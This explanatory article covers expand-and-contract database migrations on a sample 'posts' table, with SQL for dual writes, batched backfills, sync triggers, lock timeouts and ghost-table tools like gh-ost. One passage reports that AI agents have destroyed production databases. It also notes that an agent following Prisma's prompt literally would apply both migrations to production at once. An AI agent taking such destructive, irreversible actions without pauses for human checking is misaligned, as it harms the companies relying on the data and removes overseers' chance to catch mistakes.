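# Expand-and-contract database migrations: splitting risky changes into reversible steps, for engineers and for AI agents

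## Why is a live database harder to change than the program that uses it?

Expand and contract is a way of changing the structure of a database while programs keep reading and writing it. Engineers add the new structure beside the old one, move data and programs over to it, and then remove the old structure. This takes several releases, while a five-line script could reach the same end state. The extra work is justified because changes to data are harder to undo than changes to programs. A team can swap a program for a new version and swap it back, but it can't do the same with data, because every running copy of the program works on the same rows and users add to them all the time.

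A relational database, the common kind, keeps its data in tables. For example, a blogging site might have a table "posts" with 10 million rows, one per post. Every row has the same columns (title, text, author and so on), and each column has a type that limits what it can hold. The column "published" has the true/false type, with false for a draft and true for a post that anyone may read. The schema is the structure of the whole database: its tables, columns, types, indexes (lookup structures that speed up searches) and constraints (rules the database enforces, such as "this column may not be empty").

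Now the site wants to sell subscriptions, and some posts should be open to paying members only. True or false no longer covers the cases, so "published" has to give way to a column "status" with the values draft, members and public. Hodgson (2023), in *Expand/Contract*, works through this same change under slightly different column names. Teams make such changes with a migration, a versioned script that alters the schema, the data or both. The shortest one that would do the job, written for the database PostgreSQL, is this:

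```sql
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE posts ADD COLUMN status text;
UPDATE posts SET status = CASE WHEN published THEN 'public' ELSE 'draft' END;
ALTER TABLE posts DROP COLUMN published;
COMMIT;
```

BEGIN and COMMIT mark the start and end of a transaction, a group of commands that the database carries out completely or not at all. If the machine crashes halfway through, "posts" will still have its "published" column and no "status" column after recovery. The script works fine on a developer's laptop, with a hundred rows and one copy of the program. On the live site, it can block the table, break copies of the program that are still running, and destroy data. These risks are separate, since a change can block a table for an hour without losing data, or lose data instantly without an error message.

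### Blocked tables

A lock is a transaction's claim on a table or row. It keeps other transactions from doing conflicting work until the transaction that holds it ends. PostgreSQL has locks of several strengths. According to its manual, many forms of ALTER TABLE take the strictest one, which makes the holder "the only transaction accessing the table in any way".

In the script above, the first ALTER TABLE takes the strictest lock. This would be harmless if the transaction ended there, since adding an empty column is quick. But the UPDATE runs next in the same transaction. Keeping both statements in one transaction protects the data against a crash, but it also holds the lock while the database works through 10 million rows, and nobody can even read a post during that time.

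Moving the UPDATE into its own transaction helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026), written for users of its SQL Server database, warns that a single large UPDATE can hold locks, swell the transaction log (the record from which the database recovers after a crash) and put unnecessary pressure on the system. It recommends updating a large table in small batches instead. Even a brief lock can cause problems on a busy table if other requests queue behind it.

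### Incompatible versions

Even if the "posts" table were tiny and the lock lasted only a millisecond, so that the schema appeared to change instantly, the program would not change with it. A busy site runs many copies of its program on many web servers, and committing a transaction changes the database but not the code those servers are running.

Teams usually replace those copies in a rolling deployment, one or a few at a time. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Its *Performing a Rolling Update* describes how it starts new copies, waits until they are up, and only then removes old ones. Visitors notice no interruption, but the old and new versions run together for a while against one database.

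| | Schema with "published" only | Schema with "status" only |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | works | fails: "published" is missing |
| New program | fails: "status" is missing | works |

The five-line script causes failures whenever the team runs it. If the team runs it before the deployment, every old copy fails at its next query for "published". If the team runs it afterwards, each new copy fails from the moment it starts. If the team runs it during the deployment, some old copies and some new copies fail. The expand step avoids these failures by giving the schema both columns for a time.

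*Backwards compatibility across updates*, a guide for developers of the code-hosting platform GitLab, warns that old and new versions often run together for several hours in production during an update, and tells developers to treat this in-between state as carefully as a permanent one. In one deployment, GitLab began updating all its groups of servers at around the same time. The group that ran background jobs took 21 minutes, and the group that answered API requests (calls from other programs) took 54 minutes. Before the API servers finished updating, new code created jobs in a format that the old code on those servers could not handle, and some customers' builds failed.

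The alternative is to take the site down, migrate the database, install the new version everywhere and restart. Hodgson points out that the site is then down for as long as the data takes to convert, and that if something fails, the team has to reverse both the program and the data under pressure during the outage. Hodgson adds that this approach is often impossible, because nobody can force every user of a mobile app, or every outside company that calls the site's API, to update at the same time. Still, Hodgson advises teams that can tolerate the downtime to consider it, since a staged change requires several coordinated deployments and sustained attention. For example, a small internal tool that nobody uses on Sundays probably doesn't need expand and contract.

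Even adding a column can break a running application. In one case from GitLab's record of past incidents, developers added a column with a NOT NULL constraint (every row must have a value) and no default. GitLab first deploys new versions to a "canary", a small group of servers that takes a fraction of the traffic. The new code on the canary filled in the column, and the quality checks passed. But the main servers were still running the old code, which didn't set the column, so they could no longer create release entries.

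Another of GitLab's incidents produced wrong data instead of errors. Developers were replacing a column that marked certain records as templates, and had added a trigger, a small routine inside the database, to copy each value from the old column to the new one. This worked for the old servers, but the new servers wrote only to the new column, and the trigger overwrote their value with the wrong one.

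Such mismatches also cause many upgrade failures in distributed systems, a related kind of software. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analysed 123 upgrade failures from the public bug trackers of eight open-source systems, including the database Cassandra, the file system HDFS and the message system Kafka. It counted only failures that need an upgrade to occur, which excludes ordinary bugs in a new version. In 77 of the 123 cases (63%), the cause was incompatible assumptions about data between two versions. Of those 77 cases, 60% involved stored data and the rest involved network messages, so mismatches over stored data caused a little over a third of all the failures.

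One of their cases closely resembles the "posts" example. An old version of Mesos, a system that shares machines among programs, saved its state without an ID field. The new version required the field in every saved state, and every worker machine in the cluster crashed after the upgrade.

Two thirds of the failures affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of all kinds of failures in similar systems. Close to 90% did not depend on timing and would happen every time, given the right two versions and operations. Yet 70 of the 112 failures that Zhang and colleagues could date were found only after the new version's release. They attribute this to standard test frameworks running one version at a time. GitLab's canary checks passed for a similar reason, because they tested the new code and the problem was something the old code could no longer do.

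I think it's clear from the two-by-two table above that the same mechanism applies to a blog with a "posts" table, but the 63% figure may not carry over.

 

Zhang and colleagues studied infrastructure software, much of which stores data in custom formats read by hand-written code. They found their cases by searching for the word "upgrade". Their figure is also a share of failures, not the rate at which upgrades fail. According to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*, reviewers awarded the study a "Results Reproduced" badge, which supports the counting but not the choice of cases.

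*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2021 study, found 15 previously unknown bugs of this type in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and the database HBase. Developers have confirmed eight of the 15, and four of the 15 lose or corrupt data. The paper also attributes the Google Cloud outage of June 2025 to a mismatch in data format between an old and a new version of a control service. By the paper's count, users of the three systems report only about one such bug a year on average, so these failures are severe but rare.

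### Lost data

When a new version of a program causes problems, engineers usually restore the old one. In Kubernetes, this takes one command, "kubectl rollout undo". Restoring it works because the old version's files have not changed.

No such command exists for the "posts" table. The PostgreSQL manual says of a dropped column, "Whatever data was in the column disappears." Restoring a backup from the night before would bring "published" back, but it would also discard everything authors have written or changed since then.

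Right after the migration, the team can rebuild "published" from "status" exactly, with draft becoming false and public becoming true. That stops working the first time an author marks a post "members", because the old column has no value for it. If the team chose true, the old program would show a paid post to everyone, and if they chose false, it would hide the post from the people who paid for it. Ordinary use of the site therefore makes the script irreversible, and nobody is likely to notice when that happens.

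A new version can make rollback impossible even without dropping a column. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, which describes practice at Amazon, gives the example of a new version that compresses data before saving it. Once it has saved anything, the old version can't read that data, so the team can't roll back. Zhang and colleagues found a worse case while testing Cassandra. Version 4.0 failed to start on certain data from version 3.11.4, but first it wrote log files that 3.11.4 couldn't read. A team that responded by rolling back would have seen the old version crash too.

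All of this also applies to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands or calling tools. An agent can run the five-line script as easily as an engineer can, and agents have already destroyed databases that companies depended on. Staged changes give people time to notice a mistake. Teams at Amazon usually wait a few days between the two halves of a change in data format, in case they need to go back to an earlier version. An agent could run every stage in minutes with nobody checking in between, so it matters whether engineers can make agents plan destructive work in separate steps and stop between them.

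## How does the expand, migrate and contract sequence work?

While expand and contract is under way, "posts" has both columns, so every copy of the program has the column it needs, but the two columns can conflict. If an author publishes a post through a new copy that writes only "status", an old copy that reads only "published" will still treat the post as a draft. Most of the effort therefore goes into keeping the columns consistent for as long as any running program depends on either.

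### Where the pattern comes from

The idea predates its names. People who publish code for strangers to use can't find all the programs that call it, so they can't update those programs at the same time as the code. By 2002, software designers were recommending that publishers recast such changes as additions. For example, to remove a parameter from a function, the publisher adds a second function without the parameter and keeps the original working for a release or two before deleting it.

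For databases, Agile Data's *Database Refactoring* traces the same move to Sadalage and Schuh's *The Agile Database* (2002), a conference tutorial. They introduced a transition period during which the database supports the old and new schemas side by side. In *Refactoring Databases*, Ambler and Sadalage (2006) give an example in which a team moves the "Balance" column from a table of customers to a table of accounts. Triggers copy each new balance to the other table, and the team schedules the old column and the triggers for removal on June 14, 2006. Ambler and Sadalage were writing about databases shared by many applications, and they said the transition typically takes several quarters, if not years.

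The name "parallel change" comes from work on program code. In the conference talk *The Limited Red Society*, Kerievsky (2010) wanted programmers to spend less time "in the red", for example with code that doesn't compile or tests that fail. His method was to build the new version of a piece of code beside the old one and move its callers over gradually. The three-phase wording was in use by 2014. In *Agile Technical Practices Distilled*, Santos, Consolaro and Di Gioia treat "parallel change" and "expand, migrate, and contract" as two names for one technique and credit it to Kerievsky. For databases, the technique is at least four years older than his talk, since the 2006 book already has every essential part.

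The biggest change since 2006 is that teams with a single application now need the pattern too, because the old and new versions of the application run at the same time during a rolling deployment. Ambler and Sadalage thought that such a team might need a transition of a few days, and only in its test environment, so that colleagues could update their own code. TDAN, a newsletter on data management, also presents the single-application case as simple, with the team changing the schema and then updating the application.

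### The six steps on "posts"

The sequence uses four versions of the blog's program. Version A is the one running today.

| Version | Writes | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| A | "published" | "published" |
| B | both columns | "published" |
| C | both columns | "status" |
| D | "status" | "status" |

The order of steps below is the one in Barnett, in *Backward compatible database changes*, a guide from the database company PlanetScale.

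Step 1 adds the column, while every server still runs version A.

```sql
ALTER TABLE posts ADD COLUMN status text;
```

The new column has to accept rows without a value, because copies of A will keep inserting posts without setting it. Barnett would also accept a default value, but leaving the column empty is better for "posts" because step 3 relies on an empty "status" to identify rows that haven't been converted yet.

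Step 2 replaces A with B, which performs a dual write: it writes each value to both the old and the new structure. When an author publishes post 42, B sends this:

```sql
UPDATE posts SET published = true, status = 'public' WHERE id = 42;
```

Both values go into one row in one statement, so the database stores both or neither. If the new column were in a different table, the program would need to wrap the two writes in a transaction to get the same guarantee. Version B still reads "published", so a mistake in the new column doesn't affect visitors yet, and the team can check what B writes before anything depends on it.

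Dual-write code is short but easy to get wrong. An example in Microsoft's article on schema changes splits a "Name" column into first and last name. In the sample code, the line that assembles "Name" from the two parts runs before the lines that set those parts. As printed, the code would write the previous name to the old column, or a single space on the first edit of an existing user. Every program still reads the old column at that stage.

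A large program may use "published" in dozens of places, and a programmer could make this mistake in any of them. *The Limited Red Society* (Needham, 2010), a set of notes on Kerievsky's talk, describes a preparatory step called narrowed change. The programmer first routes all those places through one or two functions, then changes only the functions.

Step 3 is the backfill, which gives "status" a value in the rows that existed before dual writing began. A script runs the following statement again and again, raising the two id limits by 5,000 each time and committing after each batch:

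```sql
UPDATE posts
SET status = CASE WHEN published THEN 'public' ELSE 'draft' END
WHERE id > 0 AND id <= 5000
  AND status IS NULL;
```

If the ids run from 1 to 10 million without gaps, the backfill needs 2,000 batches. At half a second each, they take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and a half-second pause between batches would double that. An author who edits a post in the current batch might wait half a second for the save. If the script crashes, the team can restart it from the beginning, because the last line of the statement skips every row that already has a value.

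Microsoft's version of the loop updates any 1,000 rows that still lack a value, without using id ranges, and stops when a batch changes nothing. Without a suitable index, the database has to scan past more finished rows with each batch to find unfinished ones. And if the conversion formula produces no value for a row, as Microsoft's does for a user with no name at all, the loop keeps updating that row and never ends.

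Step 4 replaces B with C, which reads from "status" and still writes to both columns. Barnett calls the point just before this deployment the last chance to confirm that the new data is complete and correct, because any errors in it will reach users afterwards.

Step 5 replaces C with D, which ignores "published" altogether. There is a trap here that a reader pointed out in a comment on Microsoft's article, and the author agreed. If the old column has a NOT NULL constraint and no default, every new row that D inserts will fail. The team needs to relax the constraint before the first copy of D starts:

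```sql
ALTER TABLE posts ALTER COLUMN published DROP NOT NULL;
```

Giving "published" a default would also prevent the error. Microsoft's author leans against it, because a default could hide programs that still depend on the column.

The new choice "members" should stay out of the authors' menu until this point. Version B reads "published", which has no value for a members-only post, so the choice can't appear while any copy of B is running. Version C could offer it, but C would also have to write a value into "published", and any value would be wrong if the team had to go back to B. It is therefore simplest to wait for D.

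Step 6 removes the old column, and with it the option of returning to any version that uses it.

```sql
ALTER TABLE posts DROP COLUMN published;
```

The blog's own program no longer uses "published", but something else might, such as a monthly report, an export to another system or an analyst's notebook. Barnett suggests renaming the column before dropping it, so that a forgotten program gets an error but no data is lost. Microsoft warns against a similar trick, removing permission to read the column, because it "turns discovery into an outage". It recommends searching the database's own records and application logs for recent queries that mention the column, though it says none of these sources is complete. A team can combine the two suggestions by searching the records and logs first, then renaming the column for a few days to catch anything the search missed, since one command restores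 the old name.

### Which versions can run together

During each of the three deployments, two versions run at the same time. Two versions can safely share the database table if each one writes every column that the other reads. The following table shows the result of this rule for all six pairs.

| Pair | Safe together? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | both write "published", and both read it |
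| B and C | yes, after the backfill | both write both columns |
| C and D | yes | both write "status", and both read it |
| A and C | no | C reads "status", which A never writes |
| B and D | no | B reads "published", which D never writes |
| A and D | no | neither writes the column that the other reads |

Only adjacent versions in the sequence are compatible, so the team has to finish each deployment before starting the next. A single server still running A when C is deployed is enough to produce wrong data. The five-line script from the previous section goes straight from A to D, the worst pair in the table. B and C provide compatible steps between them.

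*Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae and Sodhi, 2013) formalizes the same reasoning for F1, a Google database spread over many servers that don't all switch to a new schema at the same moment. It gives a model for deciding whether a schema change is correct under these conditions. The paper shows that many common changes can corrupt the database, and it replaces each of those with a sequence of changes that can't.

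Adding an index can cause errors when servers change schemas at different times. Suppose one server has switched to the schema with the index and another hasn't. The first server adds a row and an index entry for it. The second then deletes the row but leaves the index entry, since its schema contains no index, and later searches can return a row that no longer exists. Jaffray, who explains the protocol in the newsletter NULL BITMAP, describes a two-part fix. All servers move in lockstep, so that at most two states are in use at once, and the designers add intermediate states so that every neighbouring pair is compatible. An index passes through four states: absent, delete-only (servers remove entries but don't add any), write-only (servers keep it up to date but don't answer queries from it) and complete. F1 fills in the index for existing rows once every server has reached the write-only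 state. Likewise, the backfill on "posts" waits until every copy of the program writes both columns.

### How a backfill goes wrong

Teams sometimes start the backfill while a few copies of A are still running. For example, the script might reach an unpublished post at 12:00 and set its "status" to draft. At 12:05 the author publishes the post through a server that still runs A, which sets "published" to true but doesn't update "status". The post still appears on the site while B is running, because B reads the old column. Once C is deployed, it reads "status", which is still set to draft, and the post disappears from the site.

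The other common mistake is a backfill that overwrites a newer value with an older one. Many scripts read a batch of rows into memory, compute the new values there, and write them back. If an author publishes a post through B between the read and the write, "status" changes to public, and the script then overwrites it with draft. Repeating the condition "AND status IS NULL" in the write statement prevents this, because "status" is no longer null and the update skips the row.

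The single UPDATE in step 3 avoids that race in PostgreSQL because the database computes the value from the current row when it writes. The guard is still worth keeping in case someone runs the script again. Suppose an author changes a public post to members-only after step 5. Version D leaves "published" at true, so an unguarded backfill would set "status" back to public, and everyone could read a post that people had paid for.

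The guard doesn't cover one case, which can occur even if a team does everything in the right order. While B is replacing A, an author might publish a post through a server running B and withdraw it five minutes later through a server running A. The row then has "published" set to false and "status" set to public. The later backfill skips the row because "status" isn't empty, so the withdrawn post reappears on the site when C is deployed. With 10 million posts and an hour-long deployment, this will probably affect very few rows, but it would expose posts that authors wanted hidden.

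A query can find them. The team runs it after the backfill and before step 4:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM posts
WHERE status IS DISTINCT FROM
      CASE WHEN published THEN 'public' ELSE 'draft' END;
```

IS DISTINCT FROM also compares NULL values, so the query counts both the rows where the two columns disagree and the rows that the backfill missed. If the count isn't zero, the team can put the same condition into an UPDATE and recompute "status" for those rows. This is safe because every program still uses "published" as the authoritative column and no post is members-only yet. Hodgson mentions a more thorough check called a parallel run, in which the program accesses both the old and the new schema on live traffic and compares the results.

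### Triggers instead of dual writes

A trigger can keep the columns in agreement without any help from the program. The trigger in GitLab's incident copied values in one direction only, and so overwrote what the new servers had written. One for "posts" has to work out which of the two columns the program meant to change:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION sync_status() RETURNS trigger AS $$
BEGIN
  IF TG_OP = 'INSERT' AND NEW.status IS NULL THEN
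    NEW.status := CASE WHEN NEW.published THEN 'public' ELSE 'draft' END;
  ELSIF TG_OP = 'INSERT' OR NEW.status IS DISTINCT FROM OLD.status THEN
    NEW.published := (NEW.status = 'public');
  ELSIF NEW.published IS DISTINCT FROM OLD.published THEN
    NEW.status := CASE WHEN NEW.published THEN 'public' ELSE 'draft' END;
  END IF;
  RETURN NEW;
END;
$$ LANGUAGE plpgsql;

CREATE TRIGGER posts_sync BEFORE INSERT OR UPDATE ON posts
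FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION sync_status();
```

In this code, OLD is the row before the change and NEW is the row about to be stored. If a new post has no "status", an old program must have written it, so the trigger derives "status" from "published". If a new post has a "status", or an update changes "status", the trigger derives "published" from it. If an update changes only "published", the trigger updates "status" to match.

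With this trigger in place, the team can skip versions B and C. It adds the column and the trigger, runs the backfill while A is still serving visitors, replaces A with D in a single deployment, and then drops the trigger and the old column. The trigger also prevents the NOT NULL problem from step 5, because it fills in "published" before PostgreSQL checks the constraint. The team still has to hold back the menu entry "members" until the last copy of A has stopped, because A treats a members-only post as a draft, and an author who pressed "publish" there would open it to everyone.

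So a trigger saves two deployments, but a programmer reading the blog's code won't see its logic. Microsoft prefers dual writes because the synchronisation stays visible in the program, next to code that already deals with the meaning of the data, and is easier to remove afterwards. It recommends a trigger when several applications write directly to the table and the team can't update them all at once. If every write already goes through a stored procedure (a routine kept in the database that programs call), Microsoft suggests changing that procedure, but advises against adding one just for a migration.

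Ambler and Sadalage also favour triggers, but they compare them with views (stored queries that programs can use like tables) and with copying values across in periodic batches. They hardly consider dual writes, because they assume that no application should have to deal with both versions of the schema. That assumption makes sense for a hundred applications run by a hundred teams, the situation Agile Data describes. A company with only one program writing to the database has less reason to accept the hidden logic of triggers, and dual writes are probably the better choice there.

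### Prisma's two-step version

Prisma, which makes database tools, describes a shorter procedure for almost exactly this change in *Expand-and-contract migrations*, whose sample output dates from September 2026. The procedure replaces a true/false column, "published", with a "status" column whose values are Draft, InProgress, InReview and Published. The first migration adds the new column with the default Draft and runs the backfill, all in one transaction. The programmer then changes the application to use "status", deploys it, and waits until nothing reads or writes "published". The second migration drops the old column.

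One advantage of keeping the backfill in the same transaction is that the column, its constraint and its data are committed together or not at all. Prisma's tool also checks, before the transaction commits, that every row with "published" set to true has the status Published.

But the recipe has no dual write, so its one deployment runs A and D side by side. After the check passes and the migration commits, an old copy of the program can still publish a post. That post's "status" remains Draft, so the new program hides it. Running Prisma's backfill again would fix that post but damage others, because it changes every row where "published" is true and "status" is anything but Published. Those rows would include a post that an author had just withdrawn through the new program. A narrower condition isn't possible here, because the default has already filled in "status" on every row.

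The single transaction also brings back the blocked table, which is harmless for a few thousand rows and an outage for 10 million.

The two-step version is enough if the table is small and nobody writes to it through the old program between the migration and the end of the deployment. An internal tool with a single running copy can meet both conditions if its owner stops it, migrates the database and starts the new version. A site with rolling deployments would have to add a trigger or block edits until the deployment ends.

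The people who run the two migrations are also responsible for waiting between them. Prisma's production command applies every pending migration, and the guide shows an example in which it adds "status", fills it and drops "published" in one run. The guide notes that in practice the two migrations reach production in separate deployments. It also includes a prompt for coding agents. The prompt links to the full guide, which says to wait, but the prompt's own six steps omit that instruction. They take the agent through both migrations on a development database and then give it the production command. An agent that followed those steps literally would apply both migrations to the live database at once.

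### When the pattern is unnecessary

A purely additive change doesn't need the sequence. If the blog needs a new column for a subtitle, the team adds the column and deploys the program that uses it. Barnett asks only that the schema change go first and that the column accept empty values or have a default. Renaming a column does need the full sequence, because it affects a running program as if one column had been removed and another added.

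Adding constraints to existing data is harder to classify. Ambler and Sadalage list new constraints among the changes that need no transition period, because they simply improve the data by narrowing the values a column accepts, but warn that the narrower range may break existing applications. On "posts", a NOT NULL constraint on "status" is safe once version B has replaced version A everywhere and the backfill has finished. If the constraint were added while version A was still running, version A's inserts would fail.

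Teams that can tolerate planned downtime don't need the sequence either, as Hodgson's advice to them implies. With every copy of the program stopped, two versions can't run at the same time, so they can run the five-line script and then start version D.

Somebody at Kerievsky's talk objected that small steps often take much longer than one big leap. According to Needham's notes, Kerievsky answered that it depends on the risk, and that changing everything at once may make sense when the risk is low. Needham also wrote that small steps make it much easier to retreat when the work gets out of hand. For "posts", the small steps require three deployments, two schema changes and a backfill, plus one more schema change if "published" has a NOT NULL constraint. Hodgson estimates that a practised team that can deploy at any time could finish in an hour or two. A team that wants time to notice mistakes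 between steps will deliberately take longer.

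## How can a large table be altered while it is in use?

Steps 1 and 6 of the sequence on "posts" are one-line commands that PostgreSQL can finish in a few milliseconds. But either can take the site down for a quarter of an hour if it has to wait for its lock, because every later query on the table then waits behind it. Other changes need the database to read or rewrite all 10 million rows, and the simplest way to do that blocks the table until the work ends.

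### A short change behind a long query

Suppose an analyst starts a 20-minute report on "posts", and five minutes later a colleague runs step 1.

| Time | Event | Can people use "posts"? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The report starts reading "posts" | yes |
| 14:05:00 | ALTER TABLE requests the strictest lock and waits for the report to end | no new queries from here on |
| 14:05:01 | A visitor opens a post, and the query waits behind ALTER TABLE | no |
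| 14:05:02 | An author saves a draft, and that waits too | no |
| 14:20:00 | The report ends, ALTER TABLE runs in milliseconds, and the queue clears | yes |

The visitor's query doesn't conflict with the report, since any number of transactions can read a table at the same time. But PostgreSQL also makes a request wait if it conflicts with a lock that another transaction is already waiting for. *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a guide to PostgreSQL's settings, explains that without this rule a constant stream of readers could keep a writer waiting forever.

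Queries waiting for one table can also make other parts of the site fail. If the blog's program has 100 database connections and sends 50 queries a second to "posts", the waiting queries occupy every connection within two seconds, and pages that don't use "posts" begin to fail.

A schema change can block queries on a table of any size. Samokhvalov (2021) reproduces this in *Zero-downtime Postgres schema migrations need this* with a single-row table. One session opens a transaction, reads the row and leaves the transaction open. A second session tries to add a NOT NULL constraint and waits. A third session tries to read the row and also waits. The idle first session causes both waits because PostgreSQL keeps a transaction's locks until the transaction ends.

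### Time limits and retries

The usual remedy is to limit how long the change may wait:

```sql
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER TABLE posts ADD COLUMN status text;
```

If ALTER TABLE doesn't get its lock within two seconds, PostgreSQL cancels it with an error, and the queries waiting behind it run. The migration script then pauses and tries again. In *Schema changes and the Postgres lock queue*, Farries (2024) says that limits under two seconds are common, and Samokhvalov's examples use 50 milliseconds. A lower limit shortens visitors' waits but causes more failed attempts.

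The pauses between attempts matter as much as the time limit. Samokhvalov considers a table whose queries normally take 0.1 milliseconds, with an idle transaction holding a lock on it. If a script retries every 50 milliseconds without pausing, an ALTER TABLE is nearly always in the queue, and the average query takes almost 50 milliseconds. With a one-second pause between attempts, the queue exists for only 50 of every 1,050 milliseconds, so most queries are not delayed.

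Samokhvalov's script makes up to 30 attempts. Between attempts it waits a random time, below a limit that doubles after each attempt until it reaches one minute. In the sample run, the change succeeded on the 12th attempt, about 29 seconds after the first. All 30 attempts would take around nine minutes on average, so they would run out before the report in the timeline finished. Samokhvalov suggests first checking for transactions older than a minute, then either postponing the change or interrupting those transactions.

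On a busy site, there may never be a moment when nobody is using the table, since some query holds a lock at almost any instant. A waiting ALTER TABLE blocks new queries, so it gets its lock as soon as the queries already running finish, often within a millisecond or two. Engineers limit this queue instead of avoiding it because, although it causes the outage, it also lets the change through.

The setting limits only how long a transaction waits for a lock, so it wouldn't have helped with the five-line script, which gets its lock quickly and then holds it while updating 10 million rows. The limit also applies to each lock separately. As *All Your GUCs in a Row* points out, a transaction with five schema changes can wait nearly five times the limit, and if the fifth change fails, PostgreSQL rolls back the other four.

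### Changes that read or rewrite every row

A time limit is enough for steps 1 and 6 because neither changes the existing rows. According to PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE* manual page, adding a column with no default or a constant default only changes the table's description. Dropping a column hides it, and the database recovers the space gradually as programs update the rows. But changing a column's type normally rewrites the whole table and its indexes, and can temporarily need double the disk space.

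An ordinary index build falls in between. The blog will probably want an index on "status" to list public posts quickly. pgfence's *The Postgres Lock Mode Cheat Sheet Nobody Gave You* notes that a plain CREATE INDEX lets people read the table but stops all writing until it finishes. PostgreSQL has a slower variant that allows both:

```sql
SET lock_timeout = 0;
CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY posts_status_idx ON posts (status);
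```

Setting the limit to zero turns it off. This is necessary because a concurrent index build spends much of its time waiting for older transactions to end, and PostgreSQL counts that as waiting for a lock. A two-second limit that protects ALTER TABLE would cancel the build partway and leave an invalid index that someone would have to find and drop.

Constraints can also take two steps. Once the backfill has finished, the team wants every post to have one of the three permitted values:

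```sql
ALTER TABLE posts ADD CONSTRAINT status_known
  CHECK (status IS NOT NULL AND status IN ('draft', 'members', 'public'))
  NOT VALID;
ALTER TABLE posts VALIDATE CONSTRAINT status_known;
```

With NOT VALID, PostgreSQL enforces the rule on new and changed rows but doesn't check the existing ones, so the command needs its strict lock only for a moment. VALIDATE CONSTRAINT then reads all 10 million rows under a weaker lock, while authors keep writing. If the team then marks the column as NOT NULL too, PostgreSQL can skip another scan because the validated rule already proves that no value is missing.

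The manual says a team can correct existing violations "at leisure" between the two commands. The database allows this, but it could be a nuisance for the blog. If the team added the constraint before the backfill, an author who corrected a typo in an old title would get an error, because PostgreSQL checks the whole changed row and the row's "status" would still be empty.

### The ghost-table method

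This problem was worse in MySQL. Vitess' *Online DDL* (2021), from a project that spreads MySQL databases over many servers, describes MySQL's traditional schema changes as blocking, uninterruptible and resource-intensive. Since 2009, engineers have worked around this with online schema change tools, which alter a copy of the table and then swap it in for the original.

Suppose the blog runs on MySQL, and the team wants to make "status" mandatory after the backfill. The tool works as follows:

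1. It creates an empty ghost table with the same structure as "posts".
2. It alters the ghost table, which is quick because there are no rows in it yet.
3. It copies the rows in chunks. With 1,000 rows per chunk, "posts" needs 10,000 chunks.
4. During the copying, it applies every insert, update and delete on "posts" to the ghost table as well.
5. When the two tables agree, it cuts over, which means that it renames them so that the ghost table becomes "posts".

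Copying rows while applying changes creates the same race as the backfill, so a copied row must never overwrite a row that step 4 has already written.

Programs keep using the original table until the cut-over, so a team can abandon the operation any time before then and lose only the time spent copying. However, the server needs room for a second copy of the table and its indexes.

The cut-over still needs a lock, and queries can queue behind it just as they do in PostgreSQL. Percona's *pt-online-schema-change*, a widely used tool, waits up to 60 seconds for a table lock by default, according to its Arch Linux manual page. That is very long for a busy site. An example command from Percona lowers the limit to five seconds.

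### Triggers or the binary log

The tools differ mainly in how they carry out step 4. pt-online-schema-change puts triggers on the original table. When an author saves a post, a trigger repeats the change on the ghost table in the same transaction, so either both tables get the change or neither does.

GitHub used this tool for years. *Introducing gh-ost* (2016), a note by one of GitHub's engineers, reports that by August 2016 migrations on the company's largest tables had brought the database close to a halt and sometimes caused outages. GitHub's announcement of its replacement tool, *gh-ost*, gives three main reasons for abandoning triggers.

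Lock contention was the most damaging problem with triggers. Each write needs locks on two tables, so contention grows with the number of concurrent writes. GitHub's engineers saw tables, and sometimes the whole database, become inaccessible. Even removing the triggers at the end of a migration could stall a busy table for up to a minute.

Triggers also made it impossible to pause a migration completely. When the server is overloaded, the tool can stop copying rows, but the triggers have to keep running or the ghost table will miss changes. GitHub saw servers go down under the load of the triggers while copying was paused.

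Finally, engineers couldn't test a migration realistically. They could try it on a replica, a second server that copies the database by repeating the main server's changes. But replicas at the time applied the changes to any given table one at a time, so they never had the simultaneous writes that caused the lock problems.

gh-ost reads the binary log instead, the record of committed changes that MySQL keeps for its replicas. It connects to a server as if it were another replica, picks out the changes to "posts" and applies them to the ghost table through one connection. An author's save no longer involves the ghost table at all. If gh-ost stops for an hour, the changes wait in the log, and it can catch up afterwards.

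| | pt-online-schema-change | gh-ost |
|---|---|---|
| How changes reach the ghost table | triggers, in the author's transaction | binary log, shortly after the commit |
| Effect on each write to "posts" | extra work and extra locks | none directly |
| During a pause | copying stops, triggers continue | copying and applying both stop |
| Special requirement | triggers on the original table | a log that records changes row by row |

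By default, gh-ost reads the log from a replica to reduce load on the main server. GitHub's *The fine print* warns that this relies on the replica's log matching what happened on the main server. If the replica has diverged from the main server, the ghost table may be wrong too.

GitHub's case against triggers is based on one exceptionally busy installation, includes few measurements, and was made by the people who built the alternative. Its account of how triggers fail under a heavy write load is convincing, but a blog with 10 million posts and a few saves a second might never have those problems. The argument about locks is also weaker for the trigger that keeps "published" and "status" in agreement, because that trigger only changes the row that the program is already writing.

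### Slowing down, stopping and rehearsing

A copy that runs for hours will probably overlap with a busy period, so engineers need to be able to slow it down. With gh-ost, they can set limits on server load or replication lag (how far a replica has fallen behind), and the copy pauses when a limit is exceeded. They can also supply a query whose result determines whether to pause, create a file that pauses the copy until it is deleted, or send a command over the network. They can change the limits without restarting the migration. pt-online-schema-change also pauses when replicas lag, and pauses or aborts when the load is too high, though its triggers remain active.

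The cut-over is the riskiest moment, and a long copy could easily finish at two in the morning. gh-ost can postpone the cut-over with another flag file. After copying the table, it keeps the ghost table up to date until an engineer deletes the file, which can wait until working hours.

PlanetScale's hosted MySQL service also lets engineers choose when to cut over. PlanetScale's *Deploy requests* calls this a gated deployment. The engineer unticks "Auto-apply changes" at the start and clicks "Apply changes" when the copy is ready. No other schema change can be deployed in the meantime. On the command line, a new request inherits this setting from the previous one unless the engineer specifies it, so a cut-over that someone expected to be held may go ahead automatically.

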